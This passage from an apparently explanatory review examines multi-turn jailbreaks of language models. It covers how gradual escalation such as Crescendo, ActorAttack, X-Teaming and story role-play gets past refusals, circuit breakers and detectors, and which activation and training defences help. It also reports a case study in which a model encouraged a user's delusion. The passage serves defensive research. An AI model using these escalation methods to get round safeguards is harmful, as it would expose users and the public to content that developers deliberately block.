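*TRACE* reports no estimates of coverage, slack or leakage. To estimate them, researchers would first have to decide which next tokens are unsafe, which requires a rule for continuing each partial reply and a judge to score the results. The theorem also assumes that every unsafe reply contains at least one identifiably unsafe token. This assumption is reasonable for swearing but less so for instructions in which each word is harmless.

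Researchers would also have to match points in a conversation to points in the training data. A strict rule might require the same partial reply in both places, which keeps the slack small but leaves few matches. Loosening the rule covers more of the conversation but increases the slack. For the sixth turn of the harbour conversation, the obvious match is the single message asking for a swearing sailor. Judging whether the two share an intent requires reading the whole conversation, which the model may have failed to do.

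The budget applies the original model's probabilities to the conversations that the new model reaches, so a factor of 0.55 does not mean that training cut the original model's risk by 45%. Because the budget adds up probabilities over many tokens, it can also exceed the number of turns. With a budget of 20 in a ten-turn conversation, a factor of 0.55 gives a limit of 11 unsafe replies, more than the conversation could contain. Without leakage, the budget would have to be below about 1.8 for that factor to limit the chance of at least one failure to less than 100%.

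Training on single prompts can still improve behavior in conversations, even though no theorem guarantees it. *TRACE* reports that its own method, trained only on single requests, lowered multi-turn failure rates, while five of seven other methods trained on the same requests raised the average rate on Llama 3.1 8B. The training method therefore matters as well as the choice of prompts.

In the M2S experiments, many multi-turn attacks still worked when condensed into one message without the model's replies, so the changing history cannot have been the main difficulty for those attacks. Training on single prompts might therefore cover more conversations if the prompts included long messages that develop a request gradually. Researchers could test this directly by training a model to refuse condensed harbour stories and then checking whether it also keeps the rule in the six-turn version.

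## What changes inside the model as the conversation proceeds?

If a long history weakens refusal because it is unfamiliar to the model, the model's internal activity should differ between a conversation and a single request. Researchers can check this in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They have found that earlier turns change how a model represents a harmful reply, and that some kinds of conversation move a model away from its trained assistant character. It is less clear which of these changes make the model comply. The studies cover gradual attacks, role-play and ordinary long conversations, but none isolates gradual story escalation.

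### Activations and probes

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in every layer. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer. The layers use information from earlier tokens, so the activations for a word depend on the text before it. For example, the word "crate" produces different activations in a shipping invoice than in the harbour story.

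An activation probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as harm, from these numbers. To build one, researchers collect harmful and harmless exchanges, record the activations *h*, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the harmful exchanges and close to 0 for the others. The weights define a direction among the activations, and *w*·*h* measures how far a token lies along it. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for harmless examples from the average for harmful ones and uses the result as the direction.

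A probe can pick up an accidental difference between the two sets of examples. If the harmful exchanges were all short and the harmless ones all long, it could score well by measuring length. Testing it on more examples of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

### The same reply after a longer history

Circuit breakers are a defence that works on activations directly. The RR model in Scale AI's study used them. During training, the developers compare the new model with a frozen copy of the original, and on harmful exchanges they penalize

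$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}},\, h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The penalty therefore pushes the new model's activations away from the ones that produced harmful text, which is why RR sometimes output gibberish. A second penalty keeps the activations for harmless exchanges unchanged. The developers reported that single-turn attacks of kinds not used in training then succeeded 3.8% of the time on average.

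In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated Crescendo attacks on the same model. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt. An automatic judge scored 54.2% of the attempts as successful, compared with 64.2% for the version without circuit breakers.

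The 3.8% and 54.2% figures come from different attacks, goals and judges, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of extra turns alone. The 54.2% is also approximate. The lowest rate for any goal was 7.1%, which is impossible with 20 attempts, so the count must leave out some attempts. The judge also did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand for their detailed analysis.

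Probes trained on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges classified more than 99% of held-out tokens correctly. They were then applied to the tokens of the final, harmful reply in each of the five conversations, not to those of the user's last request. Each reply's wording stayed the same while the amount of earlier conversation included before it varied.

With more history, the probes usually classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, most of the drop came from adding one earlier exchange. When the researchers replaced the history with a plain statement of the harmful goal, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose sharply. If the harbour story works the same way, the model would represent the boatswain's curses as breaking a rule after a direct request for swearing, but as ordinary dialogue after five turns of story.

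Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt the activations typical of harmful single exchanges. After enough turns, a harmful reply no longer produces those activations, which could explain why circuit breakers fail in multi-turn conversations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested which parts of the history matter. Putting the whole earlier conversation into one user message gave nearly identical probe results, and the attack generally still worked. This agrees with the M2S experiments, although here the single message also included the model's earlier replies. Hiding those replies while the model processed its final reply made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations and made little difference in others. The model's earlier replies seem to matter in some attacks, but the user's messages can be enough on their own.

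Five conversations with one attack method and two versions of one model are a narrow basis for a general explanation. The probes were trained only on single exchanges, so a long history might change their output for reasons unrelated to harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how well the probes capture the model's own representation of harm. Placing an unrelated, harmless conversation before the same reply would have shown whether any long history lowers the probes' scores.

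### Recognizing harm and refusing it

A later study seems to suggest the opposite. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, ran three multi-turn attack methods, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, on three small open models. They examined activations at the end of the user's messages and measured how well a "harmful" direction separated attacks from harmless conversations.

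Husieva and Alvarez measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Separation improved as the attacks progressed and was strongest when the model had the full history. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

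The two studies may be compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied probes trained on single exchanges to the model's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest results from the user's message, using a direction derived from attack conversations. A probe trained on such conversations may detect signs of harm that a single-exchange probe misses. Husieva and Alvarez also suggest that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly, which would make them easier to classify.

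They also derived a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones and used it as a proxy for refusal. This direction was only weakly aligned with the harm direction, so a model may represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

Single-message attacks can weaken the model's refusal signal, its harm signal, or both. In *HARC* (2026), the DAN prompt weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. PAIR lowered the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active, and an attack disguised as computer code weakened both. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play results look most like the DAN results, because the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as it read them. A long story could have any of these effects.

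### The Assistant Axis

Researchers have looked in the model's activations for its character, as well as for harm and refusal. Developers train a chatbot to behave as a helpful assistant, but the underlying model can produce many other characters. Persona drift occurs when the model moves away from the assistant character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this drift in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

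They listed 275 roles, among them consultant, jester, ghost and whale. For each role, they wrote five instructions telling the model to play it and combined each instruction with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge removed the replies in which the model did not take on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector **r** for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary replies to get **a**. The axis is the difference between the ordinary average and the average of the *n* roles that the model fully played:

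$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{a} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{r}_i$$

A high position along **v** means the activations resemble those of the ordinary assistant. The researchers also looked for the main direction along which the roles differed, without specifying which end was the assistant. This direction was close to **v** in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards were near the other.

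Lu and colleagues gave each model a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question on the second turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful question. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also matters, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

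### Which conversations cause drift?

Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind lasting up to 15 turns. In coding and writing conversations, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI systems are conscious. The pattern held for all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

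The writing result suggests that working on a text over many turns is not enough to cause much drift. But writing help is a broad category. In a more detailed analysis of the user messages, requests for a particular voice moved models away from the assistant end, while requests for editing kept them near it. In the sixth message of the harbour story, the user makes both kinds of request, asking for another draft and for the crew to sound rougher.

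A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message. That message's content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This does not fit well with the idea that each turn pushes the model a little further. Earlier turns could still matter indirectly, because they influence what the user writes next.

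In one of the paper's case studies, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading, and the model's position dropped at once. Practical requests for explanations then brought the position back up, and by the end Qwen refused a new harmful request about half the time.

In another case study of slow escalation, a simulated user discussed AI consciousness with Qwen, which hedged at first. As the user kept insisting that there was something more behind Qwen's answers, the model's position on the axis fell. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen encouraged the user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind. The user did not ask for forbidden content or tell a story, so this case resembles the harbour conversation only in escalating gradually.

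Longer sessions may produce drift even on topics that seem safe. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in long coding sessions from the models' writing, mainly their self-descriptions and tone. Of 23 models, 17 showed a drift of at least 0.30 on a scale where the largest value was 1.00. Replacing the history with a summary did not reliably reset the drift. These results make coding look less like a safe topic, but they do not contradict the Assistant Axis study, which used shorter conversations and measured activations.

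### Playing a role and telling a story

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares role-play with storytelling. The researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then replayed conversations to the model and measured the direction again.

In one conversation, the model played a believer in chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the measurements flipped depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the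 model adapting to the role it is playing at that moment, not changing its beliefs.

Stories changed the model's measurements much less than the role-play did. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed them, and a story about a conscious language model with its own name changed them somewhat more.

In the harbour story, the model is a narrator and everyone knows the boatswain is invented, so it is closer to the science fiction than to the chakra conversation. This is some evidence against the idea that long stories work by making the model lose track of what is real, but it is limited because each story came in a single reply and the measurements concerned truth, not harm.

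### Activation capping

Activation capping prevents a model from moving too far from the assistant end. At several layers, for every token, it replaces the activations *h* with

$$h - \mathbf{v}\cdot\min\big(\langle h,\mathbf{v}\rangle-\tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here ⟨*h*, **v**⟩ is the position along the axis, with **v** scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. Despite the name, the formula sets a minimum. If the threshold is 5, it raises a position of 3 to 5 and leaves a position of 8 unchanged.

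Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 pairings of a harmful question with a prompt assigning a persona likely to answer it. The best settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall overall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

A 60% reduction would still leave harmful replies roughly 26% to 35% of the time, because the persona prompts produced them 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models without capping. The same questions without a persona produced harmful replies no more than 4.5% of the time. The researchers also picked the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, apparently using the same tests, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit of capping.

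The 60% figure comes from one-shot fictional frames or similar persona prompts, so it does not apply to gradual attacks. The evidence for longer conversations is a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on. With capping, Qwen gave more measured answers in the consciousness conversation and did not reinforce the user's delusion.

The four ability tests did not cover fiction, and a model held near its assistant character might write duller villains. With capping, though, Qwen still agreed to play the insider-trading broker and steered the user toward legal alternatives. A model that handled the harbour story the same way could keep the boatswain in the scene and leave out the swearing.

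*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) provides further support using steering, a related technique that shifts activations by a fixed amount along the axis instead of setting a minimum. Across nine languages, steering toward the assistant end reduced the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering in the other direction raised it only to 57.7%.

### Can a detector use these signals?

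Activation probes could help developers catch a gradual attack before the harmful reply appears. They add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed, but long conversations are a problem for them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones. Training on long inputs took more than ten times the resources for similar results, and the researchers did not fully solve the problem of multi-turn data.

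The study *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested a detector based on gradients, which show how a change to each of the model's parameters would affect its output. The detector computes how the parameters would have to change to make the model begin its answer with "Sure" and compares the result with the typical pattern for harmful requests. It was designed for single prompts, so the study applied it to one or more user turns at a time and used the highest score in each conversation.

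The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B. The human attacks are the 537 MHJ conversations, and the real harmless conversations come from logs of chatbot use.

| Comparison | One user turn at a time | Three turns | All turns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks and synthetic harmless chats | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Human attacks and real harmless chats | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks and real harmless chats | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

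The detector looked nearly perfect on synthetic chats but did much worse on real ones. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones. Scoring more turns together made the detector worse, probably because harmless turns diluted the signal from the harmful ones. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, the detector did little better than guessing, and scoring all the turns together worked best.

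An AUROC of 0.31 means successful Crescendo attacks usually looked less suspicious to the detector than ordinary conversations. The detector scores only the user's messages, and in a gradual attack most of the harmful content is in the model's replies. Among the human attacks, the detector did better on request framing (0.90), which includes fiction, than on the category closest to gradual build-up (0.80).

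Even the detector's best setting on real chats would be hard to use, because it caught 51% of human attacks when allowed to flag 10% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, the detector would catch 51 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 conversations and raise 9,990 false alarms.

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) represented each message as a point, based on its wording or meaning, and described how the conversation moved from one point to the next. This requires no access to the target model's activations, so the results provide no direct evidence of what happens inside it. Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and trained classifiers to tell the successful attacks from the failed ones.

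The classifiers initially reached an AUROC of 0.99, but almost all of that came from conversation length. Failed attacks continued to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 when the comparison used only the first six turns of attacks that lasted at least that long. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61.

Some of the remaining signal may reflect which of the four models was under attack, since attacks succeeded more often against some than others. The study included no harmless conversations, and its classifiers estimate whether an attack will succeed rather than detect one under way, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.

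### From correlation to cause

Most of these measurements are correlations. A probe may detect a change that accompanies a harmful reply without contributing to it. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, probes could detect the errors, but steering the activations did not correct them in any of the seven models. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (*Old Habits Die Hard*, 2026) found that models whose past behaviour persisted in a conversation also had more consistent activations from turn to turn. The persistent behaviour and the consistent activations could both result from the text staying similar.

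Bullwinkel and colleagues intervened by hiding the model's earlier replies, then measured how the probe classified a fixed harmful reply. They did not test whether the model would still have written that reply. Their result supports a claim about how the model represents the reply, but it is only indirect evidence of why the model complied.

Capping and steering provide stronger evidence, because changing the activations made harmful replies rarer. A model's position on the Assistant Axis therefore affects how it responds to persona prompts. These results do not show that drift makes gradual attacks succeed. Pushing a model toward its assistant character might make it more careful in general, even when drift played no part in the original failure.

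The meaning of a fixed direction may also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in some conversations. The case studies suggest that the Assistant Axis keeps its meaning in a few long exchanges, but there are too few of these studies to rule out such reversals.

In the harbour story, the model might break its rule without drifting much. Writing conversations mostly stayed within the assistant's normal range, and a complaint about a draft resembles the editing requests that kept models there. If the model's position stayed above the threshold, capping would leave its activations unchanged and so wouldn't stop the boatswain from swearing.

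## Which training methods help, and do they work against unfamiliar attacks?

Training on recorded attack conversations makes a model much more resistant to the attack that produced them, but sometimes does little against other attacks. A method published in October 2026 trained models only on single requests, but it lowered the average multi-turn attack success rate by 13 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. It also increased over-refusal. These methods change a model's parameters, whereas activation capping adjusts its activations while it runs. The results cover multi-turn attacks in general, and none are specific to gradual story escalation.

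### SafeMTData

Ren and colleagues developed an attack usually called ActorAttack, or ActorBreaker in one version of their paper. The attacker asks harmless-looking questions about people, books or organizations connected with a harmful topic, and moves closer to the topic over as many as five messages. Under the no-swearing rule, the attacker might start by asking about a scholar who collected dockside slang and end by asking for the slang itself.

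To turn the attack into training data, Ren and colleagues took 600 harmful requests from an existing safety set, after filtering out any that overlapped with HarmBench. They ran the attack on a DeepSeek model and kept the conversations that succeeded. A judge found the first harmful reply in each conversation, and the researchers replaced it with a refusal. The resulting set, SafeMTData, has 1,680 examples according to the main text, while an appendix mentions 1,000 successful conversations. During training, they mixed in two ordinary instruction examples for every safety example.

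They then attacked several versions of Llama 3 8B with ActorAttack.

| Defence | ASR, ActorAttack |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on SafeMTData | 32.0% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 28.0% |
| Circuit breakers, SafeMTData | 16.5% |

Training circuit breakers (which disrupt harmful activations) on conversations instead of single-turn data lowered the attack success rate by 11.5 points. But circuit breakers trained on single-turn data did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, so the training method mattered at least as much as the data format.

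The SafeMTData models also had an advantage in this test because ActorAttack had produced their training conversations. The single-turn version lacked this advantage but still cut the attack success rate by 50 points. Single-turn training can evidently help against a multi-turn attack, but circuit breakers trained on single exchanges often failed against Crescendo and Scale AI's testers.

Ordinary fine-tuning on SafeMTData made the model less useful. Its score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell from 77.9 to 73.3, and its score on a programming test fell from 58.5 to 52.4. Fine-tuning with only 500 safety examples lowered each score about half as much, and the attack success rate was 34%, two points higher than with the full set.

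### XGuard-Train

Rahman and colleagues built a larger dataset with their own attack, X-Teaming. In this attack, one language model plans several approaches to a request, a second writes the messages, and a third scores each reply. If the score drops, the program rewrites the message and tries again.

XGuard-Train is a training dataset built from 10,000 plain harmful requests in WildJailbreak, with two to five attack plans for each. Running the plans on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 produced 30,695 conversations with an average of 5.1 turns. Where an attack succeeded, the dataset has a refusal in place of the harmful reply, written to explain the problem and fit the conversation.

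The instructions to the planning model list storytelling as one of 22 example approaches, so XGuard-Train probably contains some conversations about fiction. However, the plans give the persona to the simulated user, along with a reason for asking, whereas in a DAN prompt or a request for a swearing sailor the model plays the character.

All of the conversations came from models other than the ones trained on them, so the earlier replies in each history may differ from what the trained model would have written. This is the covariate shift described above.

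### Each dataset protects best against its own attack

Rahman and colleagues compared SafeMTData and XGuard-Train on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained one version of each model only on a general mixture called TuluMix, and the other versions on TuluMix plus either SafeMTData or 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. The project page for *X-Teaming* gives the results for multi-turn and single-turn attacks side by side. Two cells in the table below have two values because the paper's text and results table give different numbers.

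| Model and training data | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | DAN prompts | WildGuard single-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TuluMix only | 44.0% | 80.5% | 2.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama, plus SafeMTData | 8.9% | 49.1% or 93.7% | 11.3% | 27.3% |
| Llama, plus XGuard-Train | 18.9% | 22.6% or 52.2% | 8.3% | 23.7% |
| Qwen, TuluMix only | 21.4% | 79.2% | 1.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen, plus SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% | 4.3% | 26.1% |
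| Qwen, plus XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% | 1.6% | 28.8% |

SafeMTData protected best against ActorAttack on both models, and XGuard-Train protected best against X-Teaming. On Qwen, neither helped much against the other attack. SafeMTData lowered ActorAttack's success rate by 12.6 points but X-Teaming's by only 1.8, and XGuard-Train lowered X-Teaming's by 38.3 points but ActorAttack's by only 3.2. XGuard-Train helped much more against ActorAttack on Llama, where it lowered the success rate by 25 points.

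Rahman and colleagues say that models trained on SafeMTData are weak against X-Teaming because they overfit to ActorAttack. The results fit this explanation, but XGuard-Train also had about eight times as many conversations, so its size may explain part of its lead. Training a model on SafeMTData plus an equally large set of new ActorAttack conversations would separate the effect of size from that of variety.

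An earlier experiment in the paper shows that training on SafeMTData can protect against some unfamiliar attacks. On Llama 3 8B, Crescendo succeeded 12% of the time with this training and 60% without it. X-Teaming, however, succeeded 91.8% of the time with it and 85.5% without it. The researchers chose X-Teaming's settings by testing it on a SafeMTData-trained version of this model, which probably helped the attack. Even so, a developer who had tested only ActorAttack and Crescendo would have thought the model was fairly safe.

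### Two sets of figures for X-Teaming

X-Teaming succeeded on 49.1% of requests with SafeMTData and 22.6% with XGuard-Train according to the paper's text, but on 93.7% and 52.2% according to its table. A note with the table explains that these two higher results come from a stronger version of the attack, which tries up to 50 plans per request instead of 10 and allows longer conversations and more rewriting. The baseline's 80.5% has no such note.

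The most likely explanation is that the text reports the standard attack and the table reports the stronger one. A rough calculation supports this. If *p* is the success rate with ten plans, and further plans are equally good and independent, the success rate with 50 plans should be

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

That gives 97% for SafeMTData and 72% for XGuard-Train. The reported figures are slightly lower for SafeMTData (93.7%) and much lower for XGuard-Train (52.2%), as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others.

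On this reading, the lower figures are the fair comparison with the baseline's 80.5%, and XGuard-Train cut the success rate of its own attack by nearly three quarters. But a more persistent attacker could still get past the trained model on about half of the requests. The paper's claim of a 28.3% improvement over SafeMTData also uses the lower figures and is the relative difference between the two models' average ASRs, 29.0% and 20.8%.

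### Low DAN scores and high multi-turn scores

The baseline versions' multi-turn results come close to testing this topic's central question, whether resistance to single-turn role-play carries over to multi-turn conversations. They would show this if the baseline versions had learned to resist single-turn role-play.

Their training probably included such prompts. The public Tulu 3 collection has single-message safety examples, at least one of which sets up a fantasy world and casts the model as a storyteller. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B XGuard merged* describes a later rebuild that combined XGuard-Train with Tulu 3 instruction data, but this does not establish what went into the original TuluMix.

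The DAN scores also suggest that the baselines were already somewhat hardened. The Llama baseline failed on 2.3% of DAN prompts, compared with 66% for the small Llama model trained without refusals in the WildJailbreak experiment. Training on general data alone probably wouldn't produce such a low rate, although the resistance could have come from an earlier stage of training.

The same baseline failed on 44.0% of requests under ActorAttack and 80.5% under X-Teaming. For Qwen, the rates were 1.0% for DAN prompts, 21.4% for ActorAttack and 79.2% for X-Teaming. Resistance to DAN prompts did not give either model general protection in conversations.

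The size of the gap is much less informative. The DAN test uses fixed prompts that people had posted online by 2023, and each prompt gets one attempt. X-Teaming writes new messages for each model and can try ten plans of seven turns, or 70 messages, for one request. On the WildGuard attacks, which are also single messages, the Llama baseline failed 25.8% of the time. The gap between that result and ActorAttack is 18 points, compared with 42 when the DAN test is used.

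DAN scores also poorly predicted which model would do best in conversations. On both Llama and Qwen, the baseline had the lowest DAN failure rate and the highest ActorAttack failure rate. Adding conversations to the training data made the models somewhat worse on DAN prompts, and the Llama model trained with XGuard-Train also failed on 18% of another set of single-turn attacks instead of 10%. Training on conversations evidently does not replace training on single messages.

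These tests still don't cover cases like the harbour story, because neither ActorAttack nor X-Teaming is mainly about fiction, and neither study reports a separate result for conversations that build a story. The results show that models can resist familiar role-play prompts and still fail in multi-turn conversations, but they don't show how much better or worse the models would do if the conversation were a story.

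### A new way to use single-turn data

Unlike both datasets, *TRACE* uses only 400 single requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and changes how the model learns from them.

The first change concerns the preferred replies. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every word in a refusal equal weight, while *TRACE* gives more weight to the words that lead to the refusal. To find them, it compares the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed from its parameters. For each token *y*ⱼ in the preferred reply, it calculates

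$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{original}}(y_j) - \log \pi_{\text{no refusal}}(y_j), \qquad G_j = r_j + \lambda\,G_{j+1}$$

The contrast *r*ⱼ is large when the original model is much more likely than the altered copy to write that token. The total *G*ⱼ adds later contrasts in the reply, discounted using λ, which is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the preferred reply to the request for a swearing sailor is "I won't swear", and the three words have contrasts of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.4. With λ at 0.5, their totals are 1.3, 2.2 and 0.4. "I" has the smallest contrast but the second-largest total, because it leads into the refusal. *TRACE* converts these totals into weights within fixed limits, so no single word can dominate the training.

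The second change concerns the rejected replies. *TRACE* selects up to ten places in each one where the model's probability of writing the rejected token has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. At each place, it targets that token and the ten tokens the model currently considers most likely, because if training suppressed only the swear word in the sailor's rejected line, the model could choose another. The method does not guarantee that every alternative becomes less likely, and it selects places by change in probability, without checking whether the words there are harmful.

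The third change protects the model's other abilities. Developers often do this by mixing in harmless examples. *TRACE* instead adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + c\,\big\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} \big\rVert$$

The term after *c* is the size of the gradient, which determines how far a basic training step moves the parameters. Keeping it small favors solutions that need only small parameter changes, so behaviour on unrelated tasks should change less.

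### How well did it work on unfamiliar conversations?

The researchers trained five open models and tested each one on seven multi-turn attacks. Two attacks replayed conversations from MHJ and SafeDialBench. The other five were adaptive: ActorAttack, Crescendo, STAR, X-Teaming and RACE, which disguises a request as a series of reasoning problems. A conversation counted as a failure if any reply was harmful. The training data contained no conversations, so all seven tests were unfamiliar in form, though their harmful subjects may have overlapped with those in the training data.

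The average attack success rate (ASR) across all models and attacks was 28.98%. *TRACE* had the lowest ASR in all 35 combinations of model and attack, compared with seven other methods trained on the same data. The table shows each model's average over the seven attacks. The first three figures in the "before" column are calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Before safety training | Best of the seven other methods | *TRACE* |
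|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | unreliable | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

The improvement was smallest on Qwen 3.6 27B, one of the two largest models. Both had shorter training that adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the smaller gain may be unrelated to the model's size.

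Some attacks remained difficult to resist. X-Teaming succeeded 54% of the time on average and 76.7% on Qwen 3.5 9B. STAR was the most successful attack on both Gemma and Llama. Its success rate on Gemma fell only from 74.0% to 60.7%, while ActorAttack's fell from 54.0% to 10.3%. STAR is the closest of the seven attacks to role-play because it assigns a role, usually a professional one. Its success is therefore a reason for caution about how well the training would work against story escalation.

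After *TRACE* training, multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B still succeeded more often than single-message ones. The multi-turn attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, while two automated single-message attacks succeeded 3.3% and 0% of the time. The single-message tests reused other researchers' released prompts without adapting them to the trained model, so part of this gap may reflect weaker attacks.

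Five of the seven other methods raised Llama's average multi-turn ASR slightly, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. All seven lowered the average on Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3.5 9B but raised it on Qwen 3.6 27B, by 7.5 to 12.3 points. Standard training on single requests can therefore raise or lower multi-turn ASR, depending on the model.

### Which part of the method matters?

The researchers removed or replaced parts of *TRACE* on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the seven tests.

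| Version | Average multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 27.1% |
| Without the word weights | 50.4% |
| Without the changes to rejected replies | 34.9% |
| Without the penalty | 20.9% |
| With 400 general examples instead of the penalty | 36.5% |
| Standard preference learning | 58.9% |
| Standard preference learning with the word weights | 41.3% |

The word weights made the largest difference. They also helped when added to standard preference learning, and added only two minutes to training. They may help by strengthening the opening of a refusal, which the work on shallow alignment suggests controls much of what follows. But *TRACE* did not test whether its models refuse more often because of the opening words or because they recognize more harmful requests.

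The penalty made the model less safe but preserved more of its abilities. Without it, scores fell by a further 1.3 points on tests of general knowledge and 2.9 points on tests of common sense.

The results depend heavily on the settings. Changing λ from 0.5 to 0.9 raised the average ASR from 27.1% to 40.3%, and doubling the number of targeted places and alternatives from 10 to 20 raised it to 46.6%. The chosen values performed best in these comparisons, which used the same seven attacks as the main results, so the Llama figures may somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness. The researchers used similar settings on the other models without a full search, so the gains there are better evidence that the method generalizes.

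*TRACE* has not shown that single requests are better training data than conversations. All seven competing methods used the same 400 requests, and none used SafeMTData or XGuard-Train. Comparing the X-Teaming results in the two papers cannot settle the question, because the papers used different attacking models, judges and starting models. Ren and colleagues' results with circuit breakers suggest that a better method and better data could each help, so it would be worth trying *TRACE*'s word weights on conversations.

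### Irregularities in the *TRACE* results

The paper gives two different averages for the best competing methods, 52.81% in the introduction and 51.88% in the results. The second matches the rest of the paper, and the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the multi-turn results for Qwen 3.5 27B before training match those for Llama 3.1 8B to two decimal places on all seven attacks. This is almost certainly a copying error, so readers can't tell from the table how much *TRACE* improved Qwen.

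Some results for the competing methods also repeat across models. Three of the methods have exactly the same MHJ scores on Gemma 3 1B as on Qwen 3.5 9B, and two have the same score for one single-message attack on three models. Coincidence is unlikely, since every result is supposed to be an average of five runs. The repeated values make the comparison with *TRACE* less reliable. They don't directly affect *TRACE*'s own scores, which show no such pattern, but they are a reason to want an independent replication.

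The judge is another source of uncertainty. GPT-4o mini scored six of the seven tests, and the paper reports an inconsistency in its labels. In *MultiBreak*, its agreement with people varied widely across the tested models. If the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on short refusals than on long answers, its scores could exaggerate the benefit of training a model to refuse.

### Where in the conversation should the model refuse?

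In SafeMTData, the refusal comes at the first reply the judge labels harmful. XGuard-Train instead puts the refusal in place of the reply that completed the attack, which may come later. Under X-Teaming's scoring rules, a reply that contains prohibited content without fully meeting the request can score 4 out of 5, which does not count as a success. In one of the paper's examples, the reply before the successful one scored 4. A conversation in XGuard-Train could therefore contain a partly harmful reply followed by a refusal.

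If a training conversation contains a partly harmful reply followed by a refusal, rewarding every model reply would teach the model to write both. Training on only the final reply would teach it to refuse at the end but would not correct the earlier reply. Either way, a user could stop one turn early and keep the partial answer.

A different method, also called TRACE and published in May 2026, trains on the risky turns in the middle of a conversation. In the harbour story, this could mean teaching the model to be careful on the fifth turn, when it writes the quarrel as dialogue, instead of waiting until the user asks for a rougher version. Responding carefully earlier gives the user less material for later requests.

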